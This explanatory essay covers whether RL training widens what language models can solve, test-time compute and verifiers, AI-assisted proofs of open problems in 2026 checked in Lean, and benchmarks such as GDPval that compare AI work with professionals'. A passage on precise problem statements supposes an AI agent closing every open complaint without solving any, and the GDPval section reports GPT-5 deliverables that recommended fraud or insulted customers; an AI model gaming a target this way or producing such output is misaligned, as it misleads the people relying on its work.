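Another reply is that Yue's models hadn't trained for long enough. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and puzzles. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

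*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then compared a later version of this model with its starting point, question by question. Four of the ProRL researchers took part in the study. Each model had at least 1,024 attempts at every question, and as many as 16,384 at some puzzles.

| Solved at least once by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
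| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

After the long training, the model could solve some new problems, but it lost the ability to solve more than three times as many. The gain in reliability was much larger. On one set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model was right 96% of the time with a single attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle.

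*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and that prolonged training widens it again. Wu's team saw nearly the opposite in a separate 300-step run. On two hard tests, the model could solve more problems partway through than at the start, but fewer by the end. That run was much shorter than ProRL's, so it doesn't rule out a later recovery.

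Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the losses outweigh the gains because models practice on problems they can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of success is probably around 1/8, and its pass@256 is already almost 100%. More practice can't raise that figure, but it makes the model favor a few familiar solutions over others it might need on other problems. In their experiment, the last fifteen of twenty passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

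Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during this training, although more problems stopped being solvable. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems even as the total it can solve falls. When the researchers trained only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Their improved training method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On three other tests, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's.

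Cai's study of June 2026 reports a bigger shift. The team trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they picked twenty problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts or failed to solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems, then applied RLVR to a wider set. This method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

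Luck could account for only some of the newly solved problems. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the problem can count as unsolved in one test and solved in the next. But luck alone should produce about as many losses as gains, and the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed, while failing only 38 that the base models had solved.

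However, the base scores in this study are suspiciously low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, got 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt, although DeepSeek had reported 86%. The test set-up must have lowered its score, perhaps by cutting off long answers. If so, some of the gains may come from learning to answer briefly. The result doesn't depend on that model alone, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to solve 53 of the 86 problems it had failed.

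The study also doesn't test RLVR by itself, because the worked solutions came from outside. Yue's team had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions, known as distillation, widens the range of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that distillation and search change which solutions the model can learn from. RLVR without them mainly changes how often the model repeats its own solutions.

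A model that navigates mazes shown in pictures provides better evidence for RLVR alone. According to *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), the base model never solved the harder mazes, even with 512 attempts. After RLVR, it solved mazes with two turns about 10% of the time.

### One chance in a million

Whether a solution was "already in the base model" depends on how small a probability you count. Wu and colleagues note that a language model assigns some probability to every token, and therefore to every finite text it is allowed to write. In that sense, every short proof was already in GPT-2, and no training could add anything. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce a solution, but their claim is about realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

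If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a user with a verifier needs about a hundred attempts, so it is fair to say that the model could already solve the problem before further training. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, at 10,000 tokens each, the user needs about 10 billion tokens. Training that raises this rate to one in ten gives the model an ability it did not have for any practical purpose.

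For professional work, reliability matters more than this boundary. A model that gets a client's tax calculation right once in a hundred attempts is not competent to do that work. Training that raises the rate to 95% makes the model much more useful, even if it adds no new problems to those the model can solve. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the losses at high k may not carry over to the leading commercial models.

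### What one pass cannot do

Models trained with RLVR also tend to write longer reasoning, which changes what they can compute. A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers, and the number of successive steps in a pass doesn't grow with the input.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that if the network's numbers have limited precision, a single pass can compute only what a circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute, though the circuit may be very wide. Most theorists believe that such circuits can't solve certain simple problems for inputs of every length.

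In one puzzle, a ball is under one of five cups. You read a list of swaps, such as "first and fourth, then second and fourth", and have to say where the ball ends up. Following the swaps one by one takes 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. Combining neighboring swaps into pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. If the theorists are right, no transformer can solve this puzzle in one pass for lists of every length.

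A model with 96 layers can fit 20 rounds, so it should have little difficulty tracking the cups if training has taught it the shortcut. The limit matters more for tasks with no known shortcut, such as working out what an arbitrary computer program will do after a million steps.

A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. It can write down the ball's position after each swap, and each position becomes input for the next pass, which then has only one easy step to do. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this works for puzzles like this one if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number can grow as any polynomial of that length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs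 show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

A model may also write reasoning that it doesn't use. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, then cut its reasoning short at different points to measure how much its answers changed. RLVR improved accuracy, but on 19 tasks the answers came to depend less on the reasoning, and on 18 they hardly depended on it by the end of training. Where the reasoning mattered least, models trained to answer immediately did about as well. Those tasks could evidently be solved in very few passes, so the extra text added computation but no benefit.

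### Many attempts and a verifier

Repeated sampling is another way to use answer-time compute. The program asks the model for many solutions and a verifier picks out a correct one. Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured how far this took Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any RLVR:

| Attempts | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 47.5% | 16.0% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 61.4% | 26.4% |
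| 64 | 94.0% | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 78.5% | 53.3% |

On the first two tests, each fourfold increase in attempts added less than the one before. On the AIME, the gains were still growing at 256 attempts, but the figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems, and some of the gain comes from lucky guesses.

In the same experiment, after RLVR training with GRPO, the model scored 77.5%, 39.6% and 10.8% on these tests with one attempt. The base model scored 76.2%, 38.5% and 11.4% with two. The training therefore raised scores about as much as giving the base model a second attempt. But a second attempt only helps if a verifier can identify which of the two answers is right, whereas the trained model's single answer doesn't need one.

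The verifier in these tests was an answer key, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. Unit tests are a more realistic verifier. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had a model try to fix real faults in open-source software. It fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% within 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On mathematics problems without a verifier, they tried choosing the most common answer, or the one another model rated highest. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred samples, even though correct answers kept appearing among the samples not chosen.

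An imperfect verifier also becomes less useful as problems get harder. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. If half of a model's solutions are correct, 99% of those the verifier accepts are correct. If only one in a thousand is correct, 10,000 attempts will produce about 10 correct solutions and 100 wrong ones that the verifier accepts, so only 9% of accepted solutions are correct. More attempts don't improve that percentage. Much office work has no verifier even this good. For example, no program can tell whether a legal memo addresses the client's real concern.

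### More computation than training

A single answer almost never uses more computation than training did. The 256 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems, at the limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt, total only 31 million tokens, while a large model would have to process roughly 100 trillion to match the computation used in its pretraining. A popular model does pass 100 trillion tokens across all its users, after about a hundred days if a hundred million people each use 10,000 tokens a day. But that computation is spread over unrelated requests, so it doesn't make any one answer better.

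An answer can still go beyond what training alone made available, because it also draws on the computation the model does afterward. Training sets what the model can do in one pass and how often a single attempt succeeds. A model that writes out its reasoning can carry out far more successive steps than one pass allows. With a good verifier, a developer can also find a solution that the model produces only once in ten thousand attempts. A proof checker is especially good for this because it accepts essentially no wrong proofs, so people can trust a proof it accepts even after a huge number of failed attempts.

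## Open mathematical problems proved by AI in 2026

In November 2026, proof checkers accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The proof is the clearest case of a model's output going beyond its training data, because the data could not have included a proof that nobody had found. AI systems settled several other well-known problems that autumn, with very different amounts of human help.

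### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Anthropic and OpenAI both use one called Lean. Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that if the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter how the author found the proof.

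The kernel can't tell whether the theorem says what its author meant. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A correct formal version says that for every such n there are numbers p and q where

p is prime, q is prime, and p + q = n

A careless author might instead write

if p and q are prime, then p + q = n

Choosing p = q = 4 satisfies this for every n, because 4 isn't prime and an "if" statement with a false condition is true in logic. The kernel would accept this one-line proof, even though the theorem is worthless.

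Eight days before the Riemann announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not some other?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

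Computers can do nearly all the work on the last three. Only people can answer the first.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis says that every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros control how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. If the hypothesis holds, the error in the count up to x grows roughly like √x. Up to a trillion, that is around a million, in a count of about 37.6 billion primes.

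On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... The release consisted of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper.

Volunteers answered Buzzard's questions within about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

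Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one independent kernel, nanoda, checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda checked the full proof in under 28 minutes on Andrew Sutherland's machine at MIT.

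The generalized version required more human reading because its formal statements came with the release rather than from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines these statements clause by clause. Two of them require a real part greater than 0, which excludes actual zeros whose real part is 0. Those two theorems would have been false if the condition had been "at least 0".

The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which Brian Conrad had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Experts had not settled whether the proof was correct after months of reading, while computers took about a day to check 17 million lines.

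### Who supplied which idea

Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, traces the argument to a method of the mathematician Stepanov. Stepanov had reproved a related theorem about curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. His method uses polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity. For example, (x − 2)³ vanishes at 2 with multiplicity 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it vanishes with multiplicity m at each of N points, then

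N ≤ d / m

If the degree is 100 and the multiplicity is 5, there can be at most 20 points, so high multiplicity tightly limits how many points a curve has.

Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, because finding it for a polynomial involves differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says he had the two of them try to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and that he guided them to the right setting for the real one. This led them to try chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would imitate one more degree of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this proposal to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that "Claude far outpaced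 me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the result into three steps:

1. The theta lifts and other tools from number theory give an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes. The bound holds throughout very long windows, such as from 10,000 to a million, and there are such windows as far out as you like.
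2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would push those sums over the bound somewhere in a late enough window. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs a zero with real part 0.3 with one at 0.7. Since there are none to the right of 1/2, there are none to the left either, apart from the trivial ones.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

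The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result called the Stepanov determinant, to 16 November. Months of guided work with Claude preceded that period. Torres cites a comparison in *Quanta Magazine* between that work and OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) professes not to know how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computation. The proof shows what an expert and a model can do together, but it doesn't show that Claude could have done it alone.

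### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called that figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. The Lean code had almost no comments, so it was no easier to read.

Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest develops the tools it needs, many of them established theory that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove at most 8%.

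On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. It builds in one or two hours on an ordinary computer, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful one. The new version passed all of Rubinstein's checks. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of mathematics, based on the 250,000-page figure. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Both estimates are rough because each line of compact code contains more.

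Mathematicians are still working out why the proof works. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves out the main arithmetic bound. Hundreds of mathematicians attended Jack Thorne's talk on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

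Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, arguing that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but that this is no longer true, and that throwing away a correct proof would help nobody. On this view, the work of understanding the proof starts with Alpöge's release. Conrad's complaint is stronger as an objection to who does that work, which now falls largely on people who had no part in the discovery.

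### Two weaker results

Experts have already explained the proof of the quasi-Riemann result of October 2026, so readers who want to learn how an AI proof about the zeta function works can start there. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that no zero of the function has a real part above some fixed limit less than 1. It is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which sets the limit at 1/2. The closer the limit is to 1, the weaker the bound on the error in estimating the number of primes. With a limit of 3/4, the error for primes up to a trillion could be about a billion, compared with about a million for a limit of 1/2.

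In August, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a bound on the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line, where the hypothesis places all of them. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 copies of itself to vet approaches, while the people supervising it did little more than tell it to keep going. Anthropic describes the result as extending mathematicians' existing ideas. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way for such approaches to prove the full hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would allow exceptions, just as perfect squares exist even though 100% of whole numbers, in the limit, are not perfect squares.

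Claude produced a new theorem with almost no mathematical guidance in August, and a far more important one with an expert's guidance in November. The comparison suggests that choosing the approach mattered a great deal, but it can't isolate Alpöge's contribution because the models and methods may have changed in between.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether solutions to these equations always stay smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that they don't always. Scientific American explains that in rare cases the solutions "blow up", meaning that the fluid reaches infinite speed at some point. OpenAI wrote out the full result in Lean.

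The independence of the model's work is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent most of a year on related equations, using several companies' models, and made their main progress in August. They built on a research program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of their method, which OpenAI denies. If he is right, people helped choose the approach in this case too.

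Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the company's written proof. The theorem stands because the kernel checked the Lean version, but mathematicians who study the written proof may be reading an argument that no computer has checked.

### Two results in theoretical computer science

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Both include Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson reports on his blog. The problem compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

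determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Written out in full for a table of 20 rows, the determinant and the permanent each have 20 × 19 × … × 1 products, or about 2.4 quintillion. A shortcut computes the determinant in only a few thousand operations. The new theorem implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning one that uses only additions and multiplications and whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. Lance Fortnow, who studies computational complexity, called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

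The same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. If towns can be linked by cables of different costs, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects them all. A textbook method sorts the cables by cost, which for a billion cables takes about thirty comparisons per cable. The new algorithm runs in linear time, meaning the work per cable stays below a fixed limit however large the network is. Unlike a linear-time method found in the 1990s, it doesn't rely on random choices.

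The three researchers write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified, simplified and clarified the model's work. The proof is stronger evidence of what a model can do by itself than the Riemann proof, although the problem is less famous. It also reverses the usual division of labor, in which a senior researcher has the idea and assistants work out the details.

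### New ideas or new combinations?

A sceptic could say that these proofs only recombine published mathematics, and this is largely true of the Riemann proof. Its method descends from Stepanov's, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. A model that has read all that literature has an obvious advantage over people, who mostly specialise.

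But the connection between a chain of theta lifts and multiplicity does seem to be new. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to the proof's "new ideas", and other number theorists have discussed what those ideas might lead to. Experts can't fully judge the argument's originality until they understand it, and they may then find it more or less original than it seems now. Even if the proof only recombines existing tools, that would hardly be a failure. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also relied heavily on tools that others had built, but producing it took more than finding the right results in the literature.

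Either way, the output contains knowledge that was missing from the training data. That knowledge came from computation, as AlphaZero's knowledge of chess did, so producing it doesn't violate the data processing inequality. Facts about the physical world, however, require measurement. Even the Navier–Stokes theorem is about equations, in which a fluid's speed can become infinite, and not about what real water does instead.

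### Cheap and exact checking

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a wrong attempt wastes little and a right one is easy to recognise. Claude could discard 650 ideas in August, wasting only answer-time compute. A doctor can't try 650 treatments on a patient, and a clinical trial may take years to give an uncertain answer. A lawyer may learn whether an argument was good only when a judge rules on it, and a manager who reorganises a department never sees how it would have done without the change.

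These fields also lack precise problem statements like Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had agreed for over a century on what that problem was. A client who asks for a fair contract has not defined "fair", and much of a professional's skill lies in working out what the client wants. If the target is badly chosen, an AI system can meet it without achieving anything useful, as with p = q = 4. For example, an AI agent told to reduce the number of open complaints can close them all without solving any.

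Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitively test, including the work of improving AI. On this view, AI would master some tasks within a profession but not necessarily others. A program can check whether a cited case exists, a spreadsheet balances or a dose is within the approved range, but it can't yet check whether the case is persuasive, the budget is wise or the patient should have the drug.

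Confident predictions about where that boundary will stay have often been wrong. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in 2035, and as recently as July they had expected it in the 2040s.

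## GDPval: AI work judged against professionals' work

No program can check whether a legal memo is persuasive, so people need another way to test whether AI can do professional work. In 2023, they often used exams. That March, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated US bar exam, which law graduates take to qualify as lawyers.

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. In 2024 the researcher Eric Martínez re-examined its ranking and found that this score was near the 90th percentile only among people who took the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Among July test-takers, it was below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was around the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's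 daily writing, he estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

Even a correct ranking wouldn't show whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's work. Exams are useful for people because someone who can answer the questions can usually also read a case file, ask a client what happened and stay with a case for months. A model may be able to answer the questions without being able to do the rest, especially if its training data included thousands of practice questions. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in businesses, similarly argues that newer and harder exams score isolated answers, which are weak evidence of whether an agent can carry out a task or be relied on.

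### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* grades the work that AI systems produce. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks weighted more heavily. The 44 occupations include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses and private detectives. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

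Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a brief, a deliverable made by a professional and, often, reference files. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, though half take four hours or less. The main results come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI published.

An ICLR 2026 poster on *GDPval* shows one task in full. It is written for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, whose team handles reservations for new members who stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge must write the team's official instructions for entering a reservation, as a PDF with screenshots. The instructions must be easy to follow, carry the club's branding and work both in print and on a screen. The brief comes with two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots.

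Before a task entered the test, reviewers checked that it was typical of the occupation and that another professional could complete it with the files provided. A model then received the brief and files and produced its PDF without asking questions. Someone experienced in the occupation compared this PDF with the human one, without being told which was which, and explained in writing which was better. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

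Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for nine comparisons per task. The win-or-tie rate is the share of blind comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work as good as or better than a professional's. Suppose the model wins four comparisons on this task, ties one and loses four. Its win-or-tie rate would be 5/9, or 56%. The concierge would also win or tie 56% of the comparisons, because a tie counts for both sides.

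### From 12% to 85%

The table shows how often each model won or tied.

| Model | Results from | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | about 12% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | about 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | by February 2026 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

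The February figure comes from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), and the April figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The best score rose by 37 percentage points in seven months.

Because ties count as successes, a model can have a win-or-tie rate above 50% and be worse than the professionals. If two equally good workers tie 20% of the time, each wins 40% of the comparisons and has a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, won 50% and tied 21%. It lost the other 29%, so it was clearly ahead of the professionals on this measure, but by less than its win-or-tie rate of 71% might suggest.

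OpenAI seems to have stopped publishing this comparison. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave results from GDPval-AA instead, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra either, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

In GDPval-AA, an AI judge compares models' deliverables only with each other, not with human work. Models receive Elo ratings, like chess players. In July, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1,760 and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. By the usual Elo formula, the judge should prefer Fable 5's work about 82% of the time. Models have evidently kept improving since April, but these ratings can't be converted into a win rate against people.

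### What moves the score

Formatting strongly affects how graders judge the work. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where graders liked its layouts, while GPT-5 did better on plain text and made fewer errors in following instructions. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A grader could reasonably have preferred the human version of the instructions for the concierges if GPT-5's version had been correct but contained these squares.

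Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that told it to turn every page into an image and look at it before submitting. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The win rate rose by 5 percentage points, although the model had no more knowledge of the occupations than before. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at law or accounting, though it's fair for graders to consider how a document looks, because clients care about that too.

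The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader's opinion of AI writing could therefore have raised or lowered the scores of such work.

Graders also disagree about which deliverable is better. To measure this, the team gave each verdict a value of 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human won, then calculated

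agreement = 1 − the difference between two graders' values

Agreement averaged 71% across pairs of graders. Two graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If there were no ties and each grader independently picked the better deliverable with the same probability, that probability would be about 82%, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.7.

Averaging over many comparisons removes much of this noise, but a gap of two or three points between models is still weak evidence that one is better. In April, GPT-5.5 Pro, the version OpenAI sells for harder problems, scored 82.3%, less than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Brand and Burnham also point out that OpenAI hadn't said how many people graded each comparison in evaluations after the original study.

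OpenAI offers an automated grader, based on GPT-5, that agrees with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agree with each other 71% of the time. Since coin tossing would give 50%, the automated grader's improvement over chance is only about three-quarters of the human graders'. It agrees less with people when it grades OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own writing. It also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access. OpenAI still recommends human graders.

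The detailed briefs also help the models. Graders considered 89% of them well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as real instructions. In one experiment, the team cut the briefs to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. Professionals may also do worse with a vague brief, but they can usually ask someone for the missing details.

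A few tasks have become easier with time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% are written as if from a date that has now passed. For example, one asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025. The professional had to forecast what would happen, but a model with web access can now look it up.

### How bad are the failures?

A win-or-tie rate treats a slightly dull report and a dangerous medical recommendation as the same kind of loss. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other professionals to rate the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost:

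| Rating | Share of GPT-5's losses |
|---|---|
| Better than the human's after all | about 23% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the human's | about 48% |
| Bad and not fit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic | about 3% |

"Catastrophic" deliverables included ones that insulted a customer, gave the wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables were catastrophic. Someone who used one GPT-5 deliverable every working day without checking it would use a catastrophic one four or five times a year.

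The ratings covered only GPT-5's work, so we don't know how often the professionals made equally bad mistakes. Newer models lose far less often, but their win-or-tie rates don't show whether their remaining failures are less serious. A hospital might reasonably choose a system that wins 60% of comparisons and never produces anything dangerous over one that wins 85% but occasionally does.

### The same model at 74%, 38% and 12%

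The same model's scores vary widely across other tests of professional work. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on APEX-Agents, 38.2% on Agents' Last Exam and 12% on GDPx. Much of the difference comes from how the designers chose and graded the tasks.

Mercor, a company that hires experts to create tasks for AI systems, built APEX-Agents. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, according to *APEX-Agents* (2026). For each task, an AI agent works in one of 33 simulated offices, which contain many files it doesn't need. In one task, it has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The folder it works from also contains another client's documents and other countries' privacy laws. An AI model grades the answer against a list of facts it should include.

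The people who wrote the tasks also used language models to make them harder, so the tasks may be less typical of everyday work. Professionals completed only some of the tasks, which took them about two hours on average, so the scores are not a comparison with professionals. The best score in February was 30%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Mercor has revised the test since February, so some of the rise may come from changes to the tasks.

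*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) presents a test developed with more than 250 industry experts and covering 55 fields of work. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an agent may do anything a person could do at a computer, and only the result counts. In the June paper, agents fully passed fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks on average.

Snorkel AI's leaderboard for 147 public tasks gives each model a pass rate and a score that includes partial credit. Opus 5.5 passes 38.2% of the tasks but scores 63.2%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 34.2% but scores 59.3%. OpenAI's announcement of Astra used the 59.3% figure, according to the software company Vellum. Reading that figure as the share of tasks completed would considerably overestimate Astra. Experts supplied and checked the tasks, but the leaderboard ranks only AI agents.

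*GDPx* comes from SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers AI and computer chips. In it, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call GDPval "woefully inadequate for evaluating today's frontier models", partly because OpenAI designed it before agents were in wide use. They also argue that a test based on shares of GDP covers the wrong work, because they expect the most valuable uses of AI to be concentrated in a few fields. GDPx therefore leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, biology and quantitative trading.

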